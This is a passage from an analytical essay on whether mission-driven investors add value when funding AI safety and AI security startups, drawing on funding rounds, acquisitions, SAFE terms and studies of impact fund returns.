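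Oehmke and Opp also derive a social profitability index for ranking companies when the fund can't afford to help them all. The index divides the fund's gain, which is the value it places on avoided harm minus its financial loss, by the money it has to put in. In the example, a fund that values harm at its full cost gains $750,000. If it pays only the $250,000 shortfall, its index is 3. If it also buys a fifth of the investors' claims at a fair price, it puts in $1.05 million for the same gain, and the index falls to about 0.7 because ordinary investors would have bought that fifth anyway.

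The index rises with the founder's own concern about harm, because a more concerned founder needs less persuading. It drops to zero once she cares enough to build carefully with ordinary funding alone. A mission-driven investor who looks for the most committed founders could therefore pick those who would be careful anyway, although they may still need the investor to get started.

### Where the model fits venture rounds badly

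The complementarity applies more naturally to AI developers than to AI safety startups. An investor can pay a company that makes agents to make them more carefully, but a company that sells shutdown software usually has no more harmful version of its product to abandon. Without a mission-driven investor, it may not exist at all. The two kinds of investor could still fund a safety company together, with ordinary investors paying for the part that earns a market return and a mission-driven investor covering the shortfall.

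It is difficult for a mission-driven investor to pay more than the others in a priced round, because investors usually buy the same shares at the same price. The fund in Oehmke and Opp's model buys a special bond or special voting shares at a premium and leaves the fairly priced securities to everyone else. If a mission-driven investor pays a higher price for the whole round, she has to buy all of it herself, and most of her money then replaces money that ordinary investors would have provided. SAFEs with different valuation caps make it easier for her to pay more than the others.

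Oehmke and Opp also assume in their model that ordinary investors will fund any company that lets them break even. This makes p equal to 1 in the round formula for every such company, which is why they conclude that a fund can't have impact without losing money. Venture investors miss companies, wait for a lead investor and pass on small deals, so p can be well below 1 for a company that would have paid a market return. Halstead also expects more room for impact in venture and angel investing than in public stock markets. The conclusion about losses is probably too strong for seed rounds, and closer to the truth for later rounds that many funds compete to join.

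In the model, everyone can see whether production is clean, and a contract can require it. Nobody can write a comparable clause for "keeps working on the safety problems that matter", and a startup that changes its product twice in a year might comply with any clause and still abandon its purpose. The founder in the model also chooses only once. Oehmke and Opp note that control could matter many times in a longer-running model. A startup faces the choice again at every funding round, often with new investors who never agreed to the original bargain.

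Their ranking works because each company is tiny compared with the fund. But venture cheques are large and indivisible, so following the index can leave money unused. Suppose a fund has $5 million. One company needs $3 million and would yield 60 points, and another needs all $5 million and would yield 90. The first yields more points per dollar, but if nothing else is worth funding with the remaining $2 million, the fund should choose the second.

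## Which AI safety companies ordinary venture capital already funds

To estimate how likely a round was to close without her, a mission-driven investor can look at how similar companies fared without mission-driven investors. In 2025 and 2026, ordinary venture funds backed many companies that protect AI systems in use, especially AI agents. They have much less reason to back a company if most of the people it protects will never pay for it.

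### Market totals and what they count

The largest totals are the least useful, because they cover all of computer security. *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding*, which uses data from the startup database Crunchbase, gives $10.6 billion for the first half of 2026. This includes seed to growth rounds worldwide in every security and privacy category, from ordinary firewalls to monitoring of AI agents. The figures also change after publication. CryptoRank's repost of an earlier Crunchbase article gives $4.9 billion for the first quarter, but the half-year figures imply $6.2 billion for that quarter, probably because Crunchbase added rounds it learned about late.

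According to a narrower Crunchbase figure in *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026* (2026), startups "at the intersection of AI and security" had raised $855 million that year in more than 150 seed rounds, an average of at most $5.7 million. But that category includes both companies that protect AI and companies that use AI to protect other things. *Introducing Cylake*, by the venture firm Greylock, presents a company of the second kind, which uses AI to defend a customer's systems in general. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* describes both kinds among 98 security startups that raised seed rounds in 2025.

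DataTribe, which invests in young security companies, counts AI security companies separately from those that use AI to run security operations. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports DataTribe's breakdown of American deals in the third quarter of 2026, based on PitchBook data. AI security made up more than a third of security seed deals, and most of those companies protect AI agents. This is the best of these figures for judging p, although it counts deals instead of dollars, and the number of security seed deals had fallen for two quarters in a row.

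None of these totals covers alignment research, and they include an evaluation company only if somebody has classed it as a security firm.

### Who paid for recent rounds

| Company and product | Amount | Stage and date | Lead or other named investor | Mission-driven investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera, data protection | $600 million | Series G, June 2026 | Evolution Equity Partners | None known |
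| Cyera | $400 million | Series G extension, September 2026 | Goldman Sachs Alternatives | None known |
| Alice, red-teaming and protection of models | $140 million | Late stage, August 2026 | Apax Digital | None known |
| Runlayer, control of AI agents | $30 million | Series A, June 2026 | Felicis | None known |
| Hush Security, access for software and AI agents | $30 million | Series A, July 2026 | Akamai took part | None known |
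| Dante Security, tracing of AI agents | $10 million | Seed, November 2026 | NFX | None known |
| Guardrail Technologies, AI security | Nearly $3 million | Two seed rounds, October 2026 | Filter Fund Venture Capital | None known |
| Sequent, mathematical proofs about code | $2.2 million | Pre-seed, November 2026 | Frachtis and Metaplanet | Metaplanet |

A company with no known mission-driven investors may still have some, because a wealthy engineer can put in $50,000 without anyone announcing it. But a personal cheque that small rarely decides whether a $30 million round closes. Dina names a dozen investors in Alice, including the venture firms CRV and Norwest, Samsung Electronics and the security company SentinelOne. None of them is known for investing to reduce the risks from AI.

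Investors seem to have competed for some of these rounds. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) reports that Felicis led Runlayer's Series A, and according to a Fortune headline, the venture investor Vinod Khosla wanted "every available dollar" of the round. A mission-driven investor who took $5 million of it would almost certainly have displaced another investor.

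Dante's round suggests that p can be high even for a very young company. *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is less than a year old and is only now getting its first paying customers. But its chief executive ran the Israeli operation of Imperva, an established security firm, and a co-founder also worked there. *Guardrail Technologies Raises Nearly $3 Million Across Two Seed Rounds* (Bipsiq, 2026) describes a much smaller raise. If investors were less eager to fund Guardrail, an additional investor might have mattered more, though the company may simply have wanted less money.

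Sequent is the only company in the table with a known mission-driven backer, Metaplanet. It already had a paying customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, and Dina reports that Frachtis and Metaplanet led the round jointly. The announcement doesn't show how much difference Metaplanet made. Metaplanet changed little if Frachtis would have led alone and found another $1 million elsewhere, but it may have made the whole round possible if Frachtis invested only because Metaplanet did.

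The table also leaves out several large rounds. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports a Series B that will pay for the protection of AI coding agents. Resect AI, which works on AI hallucinations, started with $25 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Startup takes on AI hallucinations with $25M*). Two of Whiting's monthly lists for the trade magazine CRN, *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) and *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026), describe AI security as popular with venture investors.

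However, a company that raises a seed round easily can still fail to raise the next one. Zorz reports that a strong Series A candidate now has about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, while the rule of thumb a few years ago was $1 million. The number of Series A deals across all sectors has stayed roughly flat since early 2025, while seed deals have increased. Very large rounds also skew the venture totals. In the second quarter of 2026, rounds of at least $100 million took 81% of venture dollars, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). A safety startup with one excellent product and $500,000 in contracts could therefore have a p of 0.9 at seed and 0.4 at Series A.

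### Why ordinary funds expect a return

A venture fund usually makes money when a startup goes public or a larger company buys it. Many large companies have bought AI security startups. The first eight deals below come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which covers the 18 months to autumn 2025, and the other three are from 2026. Many of the prices are estimates or come from press reports.

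| Buyer | Company bought | Price | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Protection for AI systems |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Checks on AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control over a business's use of AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Guardrails for models and agents |
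| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of threats involving AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of AI use at work |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Assessment of risks from AI |
| Cyera | Oasis Security | $1 billion | Identity checks for AI agents |
| F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Limits on what AI agents do |
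| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million | Tests and simulated attacks on agents |

Forrester explains that security vendors bought AI protection instead of building it because they wanted specialists and a product quickly, and because they feared being the only large vendor without one. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) reports that F5's products can block traffic but lack information about what an agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity's products have that information but can block actions only where other companies' platforms let them. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fiddler accounts for about four-fifths of the combined price.

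Some venture-funded AI security startups found buyers soon after they raised money. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) named four startups that protect the AI tools employees use: Virtue AI, WitnessAI, Zenity and Astrix Security. By December 2026, F5 had agreed to buy Zenity and Fortinet had acquired Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*).

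Some early investors did very well. Prompt Security's reported sale price was more than ten times what it had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). Pangea's investors made a significant return on its sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025). CalypsoAI had raised over $40 million, so its price was at most 4.5 times that amount. Paladin Capital Group, which first invested in 2020 and so presumably paid less than later investors, promised its backers "excellent returns".

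The number of possible buyers for a startup can determine whether investing in it is profitable. For example, a hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of five AI security startups for 20% of the shares, and later rounds reduce each stake to 16%. If one startup sells for $250 million and the other four fail, the fund gets back $40 million on its $25 million. If only one startup in ten sells at that price, the fund loses a fifth of its money on average. A company that does excellent alignment research may have so few possible buyers that its chances of such a sale look more like one in ten than one in five.

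AI laboratories have begun to buy such companies too. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI is acquiring Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, to add automated red-teaming to its platform for businesses. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026. Such acquisitions give ordinary investors another way to make a return on an evaluation company. For a mission-driven investor, a sale to a laboratory could reduce V, because outsiders have less reason to trust an evaluator owned by the laboratory whose models it tests.

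A busy acquisition market doesn't guarantee a return for startups that arrive later. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Zorz (2026) reports KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care's views on which AI security products will last and which will become features of larger products. Once a big vendor includes a guardrail in a package its customers already own, a new guardrail startup has fewer customers and potential acquirers. So p could fall for late entrants even while the totals for AI security keep rising.

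### Where ordinary money is scarce

Ordinary investors have paid very large sums to some AI companies that had no prototype, even though they had reason to be reluctant without a product to test or customers to ask. PitchBook lists a $2 billion round for Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and a $480 million seed round for another AI laboratory, humans&. Safe Superintelligence says its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so its investors may have been paying for the chance to own part of a very powerful AI system. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was also well known for co-founding OpenAI. Dante's founders were much less famous, but security investors could easily check what they had done. Money before a prototype is therefore scarce mainly for founders whom investors don't know and for research that won't produce a valuable AI system.

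A company that sells only to a few laboratories has little room to grow. If five laboratories each pay $1 million a year for an evaluation tool, the company earns $5 million, which is above the usual bar for a Series A. But it has nobody else to sell to, and it would lose a fifth of its revenue if one laboratory built its own tool. Alice's customers include several laboratories, but it also sells protection to other businesses, and it had spent eight years collecting examples of harmful online material before this round. Having laboratories as customers probably helped Alice raise money because it could use them to impress everyone else. Fiddler and Dreadnode also sell testing to businesses that run AI agents. Ordinary venture capital is likely to be scarce only for evaluation companies that can't sell to other businesses, for example because they test for dangers that only the most advanced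 models pose.

Ordinary venture capital is most likely to be scarce for products that nobody has a use for until a legislature acts. Suppose a startup makes a device that proves how much computing power a data centre has used to train a model. A government that limited training runs would need such proof, but until a government sets such limits, AI developers have little reason to pay for it. Investors would have to guess whether and when the rule will come, and a fund that must return its money within about ten years can't wait indefinitely. Other kinds of compliance software are easier to sell because businesses can want them to satisfy existing laws or their own customers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that Anaconda, which makes tools for programmers, bought Enkrypt AI partly for its governance and compliance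 features. Ordinary investors can also bet early on demand that hasn't arrived, as Paladin did when it backed CalypsoAI two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Ordinary investors also have reason to fund a startup that gives its software away, because it can charge for support, hosting or extra features. Promptfoo has an open-source testing tool, which OpenAI has said it will keep improving. &Truth, a company that uses AI to prove code correct, raised $70 million at seed with plans to release open-source work, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. It is a public benefit company, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose alongside profit, so some of its investors may care about more than the return. Ordinary money is much scarcer for findings that any laboratory can read and apply, such as a training method that makes models less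 likely to deceive, because the company may have nothing left to sell once it publishes them.

&Truth and Sequent also show how much funding can vary within one field. Both use AI to find proofs about software, but &Truth raised about 32 times as much. Its founders include professors at Stanford and the National University of Singapore. Sequent's founders include a former Google DeepMind safety researcher, and the company had already found a customer. An investor who knew only that formal verification attracts venture capital could be badly wrong about p for either company. &Truth's $70 million affects Sequent's V as well as its p, because a well-funded rival may build the same tools anyway.

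### The companies missing from the data

Funding databases list only companies that raised money. If a founder spends eight months pitching an AI safety startup, fails to raise, and takes a job at a bank, the databases show no round. A low p is therefore hardest to detect among startups that never raised money, which is where it matters most.

Suppose 100 AI security startups look for seed money without help from mission-driven investors. Half have founders with strong records in the industry, and 45 of those 50 raise a round. Of the 50 with unknown founders, only 10 do. The probability of raising a round without mission-driven investors, p, is therefore 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. But the database will show only the 55 successful rounds, each with an ordinary lead investor, so a reader could easily conclude that ordinary capital funds any startup in this field.

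The smallest successes are also easy to miss, because founders don't always announce them. A first cheque of $100,000 that lets two researchers leave their jobs might never be made public, even though it could have the largest effect.

An investor can partly correct for this with her own records. If she turned down 25 companies in a field last year and 15 of them raised money anyway, p for those companies was 0.6. She probably rejected the weaker ones, so p for the companies she accepts is likely higher. Accelerators could do the same with their rejected applicants and would have many more cases.

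### Rough estimates of p

The figures below are estimates of the chance that a company's round would close without a careful mission-driven investor who wanted to back it. They are judgments based on the rounds, acquisitions and exceptions above.

| Type and stage | Rough p |
|---|---|
| Security for AI agents, Series A or later, at least $3 million in recurring revenue | 0.95 |
| Security for AI agents, seed, founders with a strong record in the industry | 0.9 |
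| Security for AI agents, seed, unknown founders | 0.4–0.7 |
| Security for AI agents, Series A, much less than $3 million in recurring revenue | 0.3–0.6 |
| Evaluations for many kinds of business, seed | 0.6–0.9 |
| Evaluations for a few laboratories only, seed | 0.2–0.6 |
| Alignment research, famous founders | 0.8–0.95 |
| Alignment research, little-known founders and no product | 0.05–0.3 |
| Hardware verification that depends on future rules, seed | 0.1–0.6 |
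| Research for publication with nothing to sell | Below 0.05 |

The range for hardware verification is wide because it is based on reasoning about who would buy the product, with no record of funding rounds to check it against. The two rows on alignment research are far apart because a few exceptions shouldn't raise the estimate for everyone. Two such exceptions, Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, have raised ordinary venture money, but that is weak evidence that three unknown researchers with a good idea could do the same.

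### Neglectedness as a proxy

It is often easier to count the funds that invest in a field than to estimate p for one company. Neglectedness, meaning how little money or attention a problem receives, can therefore serve as a rough proxy for additionality. If n other funds consider a company and each has an independent chance q of funding it, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each fund has a 10% chance of investing in a company (q), the chance that at least one invests (p) is 0.19 with two funds, 0.65 with ten and 0.96 with thirty. The first few funds to enter a field remove most of a mission-driven investor's advantage, and the twentieth makes little difference. In reality p rises more slowly, because funds copy one another and reject companies for the same reasons. If three companies in ten have no plausible customers and every fund rejects them, the average p can't exceed 0.7, however many funds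 enter.

Investors who wanted to replace animal farming have already faced this situation. Early makers of plant-based milk and other vegan products might have received no funding without investors who cared about the cause. By early 2019, at least 55 funds were investing in alternatives to animal products. Investors had put in more than $1.7 billion, and larger corporations had spent at least $2.8 billion on acquisitions. The most promising startups were turning investors away, and seed and Series A had become the most crowded stages. An investor who still assumed the field was neglected would mostly have pushed up valuations.

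The money spread unevenly, however. Of 42 prominent startups in the field, 38 sold consumer brands. Few investors looked at companies making better ingredients or production equipment, and almost none funded equipment to stun farmed fish before slaughter, which could reduce suffering but had much less appeal. AI agent security now attracts investors as the consumer brands did, while a tool for checking compliance with a future AI treaty is closer to the fish-stunning equipment. An investor who calls all of AI safety neglected or crowded will miss this difference.

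Ordinary investors can also lose interest in a field they once funded. Investment in alternative proteins fell steeply after 2021, when sales disappointed, and companies that would once have had several funding offers struggled to get one. The same could happen in AI security if the large vendors finish buying what they need. A monitoring startup with a p of 0.9 in 2026 might have a p of 0.4 two years later, even with the same team and a better product.

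## Funding what others decline: worse terms or better information

Ordinary investors may turn a company down because it is a bad investment at the price the founders want, or because they have misjudged it. A mission-driven investor who funds it anyway gives up money in the first case but may do very well in the second. In both cases, the company was unlikely to get the money elsewhere, so either investment can be additional.

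Brest and Born list five kinds of concession: price, pledge, position, patience and purpose. They take the list from Debra Schwartz of the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that also makes investments. They add perspicacity, which means noticing opportunities that ordinary investors miss and requires no sacrifice.

### Five ways to accept a worse deal

*Catalytic Capital* (Leijonhufvud, Locascio and colleagues, 2019) defines the five concessions for impact investing in general. The examples below apply them to AI safety startups, using invented numbers.

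Conceding on price means accepting an expected return that is too low for the risk. In a startup, this usually means paying more per share than other investors would.

A startup that studies deception in AI models might need to borrow $1 million for computing power, but a bank will probably refuse if the startup has no revenue. A mission-driven investor could guarantee the loan by pledging to repay the bank if the startup can't. She pays nothing at the start, but if there is a 30% chance that she has to repay the whole loan, the pledge costs her $300,000 on average, minus any fee she charges.

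Conceding on position means agreeing to lose money before the other investors do. Suppose a mission-driven investor puts $2 million into a company, ordinary investors put in $3 million, and the company later sells for $4 million. On equal terms, she would get back $1.6 million. If she had agreed to be repaid after the others, they would recover their full $3 million and she would get $1 million, so the concession would cost her $600,000.

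Patience means waiting longer, or for an uncertain time, to get the money back. An investment of $1 million that becomes $5 million earns 22% a year if it takes eight years and 12% if it takes fourteen. An investor who could earn 22% a year elsewhere at the same risk should pay only about $300,000 today for $5 million in fourteen years. If she pays $1 million, the other $700,000 is a concession. A company that makes hardware for verifying AI treaties may well need patient investment.

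Purpose means adapting the investment to the company's needs, for example with a small cheque or unusual paperwork. A company that sells evaluations to five AI labs might earn steady profits for years without anyone offering to buy it. Leijonhufvud and colleagues mention redeemable equity, which a company can buy back from the investor over time. The investor could double her money this way, but she would give up the small chance of a fiftyfold gain that venture funds rely on to cover their failures.

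### The gift inside a SAFE

The grant equivalent of a concessionary investment is the sum paid minus the market value of what the investor receives. An investor who puts $100,000 into a SAFE with a $10 million post-money cap gets about 1% of the company. If the market would value the company at $6 million, that 1% is worth $60,000, and the other $40,000 is a gift. More generally,

grant equivalent = amount invested × (1 − market value ÷ cap).

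The cap is a maximum price, though this formula treats it as fixed. Under Y Combinator's *Postmoney Safe with Valuation Cap*, the money converts to shares at the cap's price or the next round's price, whichever gives the investor more shares. If the next round values the company below $10 million, she gets more than 1%. The size of the gift therefore depends on what might happen to the company. If we ignore the wait, each company in this table is worth $6 million on average.

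| What could happen next | Average value of the $100,000 SAFE | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances of a round at $12 million or failure | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Equal chances of a round at $12 million, a round at $6 million, or failure | $73,000 | $27,000 |
| A round at $6 million for certain | $100,000 | 0 |

The $40,000 figure suits a company that will either do well or fail, as many startups do, but it is too high for one that will probably raise its next round at a modest price.

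The gift goes to the founders and other existing shareholders, who keep another two-thirds of a percent of the company, worth $40,000. At a $6 million cap, the company would have received the same $100,000 and sold 1.67% of its shares instead of 1%, so the higher cap gives it nothing extra to spend. In Brest and Born's example of a cheap loan to a clinic, by contrast, the clinic can spend the interest it saves on patients.

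The investor could give the company more to spend by paying $167,000 for 1.67%. Alternatively, she could invest $60,000 at a $6 million cap and donate $40,000. She would still own 1% and the company would still have $100,000, but she could require it to spend the donation on publishing its safety tests. The Gates Foundation similarly combined $11 million in equity with a $4 million grant to bKash, a mobile banking company in Bangladesh.

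### The Safe AI Fund and Y Combinator

Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund offers startups the terms in the example. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that it invests $100,000 through a SAFE with a $10 million cap. The funding directory Granted AI describes the cap as post-money and says the fund has backed more than 25 companies, so its first cheques total roughly $2.5 million or more.

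Ralston used to run Y Combinator, so its terms are a natural comparison. According to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, the accelerator now invests $500,000 in each company. The first $125,000 buys a fixed 7%, a price Ralston (2020) announced in *A New Standard Deal*. The other $375,000 goes into a SAFE with no cap of its own, which gets the best terms given to any other SAFE investor between roughly the start of the programme and the next priced round. If the lowest cap among those investors is $10 million, the $375,000 buys another 3.75%.

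Carta's figures roughly indicate what other investors pay. Walker (2025) reports in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms* that the median startup raising $500,000 on SAFEs in 2025 sold 7% of the company, and that a startup raising $1 million should expect to sell about 10%.

| Deal | Amount | Stake | Stake per $100,000 | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | $100,000 | 1% | 1% | $10 million |
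| Y Combinator, fixed part | $125,000 | 7% | 5.6% | $1.8 million |
| Y Combinator, whole deal with other SAFEs at $10 million | $500,000 | 10.75% | 2.15% | $4.7 million |
| Typical startup on Carta | $500,000 | 7% | 1.4% | $7.1 million |
| Typical startup on Carta | $1 million | 10% | 1% | $10 million |

The Safe AI Fund pays more than twice as much per share as Y Combinator, but this doesn't show that it is making a concession. Y Combinator's *The New Deal* says most founders join for the advice, the network and the programme, not the money. Part of Y Combinator's stake is therefore payment for services. The Safe AI Fund also mentors its founders, but it is much newer and founders probably value its name less. Walker concludes that Y Combinator's price is in line with the market, but he counts only the 7% stake and leaves out the equity that the second SAFE will buy.

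Carta's medians are a better benchmark, but still inconclusive. The fund's cap equals the typical price for a startup raising $1 million. If the fund's companies are more like those raising $500,000, the formula puts the gift at up to $29,000 per cheque. The fund's companies may also be at an earlier stage than either group. Walker adds that prices vary widely at this stage and depend more on the people than on the business.

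A fund that offers every company the same valuation cap may get a bargain on some and overpay for others. A founder who has already sold a successful security company might get a $20 million cap elsewhere, while two unknown researchers might get no offer at all. The fund's terms are most generous to the companies that the market values least, and founders with better offers have less reason to accept them. This probably leaves the fund with more companies that have a low p. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston also hopes to fund a broad range of work, from information security, which ordinary investors already like, to tools for negotiating treaties, which have far fewer buyers.

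A low cap can hide a concession too. If an investor accepts a $2 million cap for a company the market values at $500,000, three-quarters of her cheque could be a gift. A high cap may only mean that several ordinary funds were bidding. To find out whether she is making a concession, she could ask the founders what other offers they have, or ask a couple of ordinary funds what they would pay.

### How a concession can fail

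Brest and Born write that a concessionary investment has impact "virtually by definition" if the company can use more capital, because no ordinary investor would offer such good terms. This overstates the impact of investors who overpay for shares. If another investor would have supplied the same $100,000 at a $6 million cap, overpaying makes the founders richer but doesn't change the product. Overpaying does more if the founders would have rejected the $6 million cap and given up.

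The gift can also go to other investors. In the example about position, the mission-driven investor gives up $600,000 so that the others get all their money back. If they would have invested on equal terms anyway, she has only made their deal safer. Brest and Born acknowledge that some people find such subsidies galling, but they think a subsidy has impact if it attracts investors who would have stayed away. In 2012, for example, Goldman Sachs invested $9.6 million in a programme to stop young people returning to jail in New York, and a grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies reduced its risk. The grant's effect depends on whether Goldman Sachs would have taken the full risk itself.

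Subsidies can also hide a company's inefficiency. Suppose a startup's tool misses most of the dangerous things AI agents do, and its test customers have stopped using it. Ordinary investors refuse to put in more money, but a mission-driven investor adds $1 million because she cares about the problem. The company survives another year, and six good engineers keep working on a bad tool when they could have joined a better safety company. She could avoid this by deciding in advance what would make her stop, such as a failed independent test.

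A subsidised startup that undercuts a better rival can harm the whole field. If it charges $30,000 a year for monitoring that costs $50,000 to provide, ordinary investors may conclude that no company can charge enough to cover its costs, and stay away. Leijonhufvud and colleagues quote Bannick and Goldman of Omidyar Network, an investment group, who consider subsidies less essential, and potentially harmful, when a company's customers have plenty of money. Banks and AI laboratories certainly do, so subsidising what they buy makes more sense if the product mostly protects people who aren't customers.

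Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) argues that funds that put impact first need subsidies to build markets that include everyone, not just to make up for weak performance. Small businesses in communities that the market excludes cost more to reach and support, so a fund that serves them has higher costs even if it is managed well. This argument partly applies to AI safety. A safety startup can have low revenue and a high V, but a startup with a useless product also has low revenue, so an investor who no longer looks at revenue needs some other way to tell the two startups apart.

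She also needs to know how long the subsidy will last. In 2007 the impact investor Acumen invested $1.5 million in Dial 1298, an ambulance service in Mumbai, taking more risk than the expected return justified. Leijonhufvud and colleagues report that the service later borrowed from financial institutions in India and abroad. A treaty verification startup could follow a similar path once a treaty creates customers. A company that publishes all its research and has nothing to sell will need subsidies indefinitely, and a grant to a nonprofit might pay for the same research more simply.

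### Seeing demand before the market does

An investor who is good at spotting what others miss can fund neglected companies without giving anything up. Brest and Born quote David Chen of the investment firm Equilibrium Capital, who describes this skill as "I see something that you don't see."

Ordinary investors can pass up a good investment even when they know about the company. Some are too sceptical that a business promoted for its social value will make money, and Ralston complains that even the word "safe" has become loaded in discussions of AI. Others use rules of thumb that save time on typical deals but exclude unusual ones. For instance, a fund that requires $3 million in recurring revenue will reject a company that is about to gain customers.

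A hypothetical startup makes software that shows insurers why an AI agent made a costly mistake. The company will be worth $60 million if insurers begin to require such software within three years, and nothing otherwise. Investors want to triple their money on average, and the founders are asking for a $6 million valuation.

| | Ordinary funds | Mission-driven investor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that insurers require it | 15% | 40% |
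| Average future value | $9 million | $24 million |
| Highest valuation worth paying | $3 million | $8 million |
| Average return at $6 million | 1.5 times | 4 times |

Half of the investor's cheque is a gift by the ordinary funds' estimate, but by her own estimate the investment is a bargain that she would take even if she cared only about money. Whichever estimate is right, the company gets money that nobody else would have provided. How much good the money does still depends on whether her forecast is right, because the software protects nobody if no insurer wants it.

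If she is right, other investors will soon notice, so her main contribution is to fund the company earlier. Suppose insurers start asking for the software nine months after she invests, and ordinary funds would have backed the company then. If the company's V is 100 points, spread evenly over 25 months, those nine months are worth 36 points. If there is also a one in four chance that the founders would have given up while waiting, her investment is worth 52 points. But there is only a 40% chance that insurers will want the software at all, which reduces the expected benefit to about 21 points. If the market will never want a company's product, its whole V can depend on mission-driven investors, but they have to keep funding it.

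Insight is hard to distinguish from optimism. Brest and Born warn that enthusiasm for a social goal can make an investment look better than it is. People who worry about AI may be especially likely to think that everyone else will soon worry too. Even if ten investors make honest guesses about a company's value, the one who guessed highest will usually be the one who invests, and that guess is probably too high. An investor can test her judgment by writing down forecasts, such as "three large insurers will require this by the end of 2027", and seeing how often they come true.

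Brest and Born also suspect that some investments on market terms contain hidden concessions, such as research that an ordinary investor wouldn't bother to do. If the investor spends 60 hours studying the insurance startup and her time is worth $300 an hour, the research costs her $18,000. That is 18% of a $100,000 investment but less than 0.2% of a $10 million one. David Wood, replying to Brest and Born, argues that impact investors can be useful because, unlike most conventional investors, they are willing to work through complicated and ambiguous deals. An investor who does this work for free subsidises the company even if she pays the market price for its shares.

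### What impact funds earn

Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, compared 159 impact funds, which are venture and growth funds with both social and financial goals, with 4,500 ordinary ones. All were started between 1995 and 2014. The average annual return was 3.7% for the impact funds and 11.6% for the others. Much of this gap came from differences in when, where and in which industries the funds invested. Adjusting for these differences and for the funds' size and experience reduced the gap to 4.7 percentage points a year. Annual returns were available for only 76 of the impact funds.

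A low return could also be bad luck, so the researchers tested whether investors had accepted it knowingly. They estimated the return investors could have expected from each fund when it was raising money, based mainly on how the same managers' earlier funds had done. They then looked at which funds about 3,500 investors chose. They estimated that impact funds attracted as much money as ordinary funds with expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year higher, meaning investors were willing to give up that much return for impact.

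If the market return is 15% a year and the investment lasts eight years, giving up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year is roughly equivalent to granting 16% to 23% of the money. On a $100,000 cheque, that is $16,000 to $23,000, well below the $40,000 in the SAFE example.

Development organisations and foundations gave up 3.4 to 6.2 points, more than the average investor. But some of the other investors had reasons besides a mission. American banks have to show regulators that they serve local communities, and public pension funds face political pressure to invest at home.

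The results carry over poorly to AI safety startups. Only 6% of the impact funds focused on information technology, compared with 45% of the ordinary funds, and nearly a quarter of the impact funds focused on Africa. The lower returns also don't show that the companies got better terms. The impact funds could have earned less because of the extra costs that Miller Center describes, or because their managers picked worse companies.

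In *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022) adjusted returns for how strongly funds rise and fall with the stock market. If a fund usually moves twice as far as the market, it should gain about 60% when the market gains 30%, even if its managers have no skill. A fund that usually moves in step with the market and gains 35% in the same period has done better for its risk, although it earned less. Jeffers and colleagues found that impact funds moved less with the market than ordinary venture funds did, so comparing raw returns in good years makes impact funds look worse than they are.

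One paper used the cash flows of 94 impact funds from 1999 to 2017. After adjusting for market risk, these funds fell short of the stock market by $0.45 for every dollar invested, and American venture funds fell short by $0.44. Funds of the same type, starting year and similar size fell short by $0.31, but the difference between them and the impact funds was not statistically significant. Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024) reports the same overall conclusion from the published version of the paper.

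The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Barber and colleagues didn't have the cash flows needed to adjust for market risk in this way. Jeffers and colleagues looked only at funds that aimed for a market return, so their results don't show how much return an openly concessionary investor gives up. Their finding about risk may not apply to AI safety startups. A fund that holds farms and small lenders can do well when technology shares fall, but a company that sells monitoring for AI agents probably can't if its customers are cutting their spending on AI.

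An impact fund that earns a market return may have found good companies that others missed, or bought the same companies as everyone else. Jeffers and colleagues favour the view that barriers such as poor information or bias keep ordinary investors out of these deals. They cite research by Cole and others on one large impact investor that beat the market by 15% over nearly seven decades, apparently because capital didn't flow freely between countries. A safety startup in San Francisco doesn't face that barrier, though its investors may still misjudge its research.

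### Whether impact investors take harder deals

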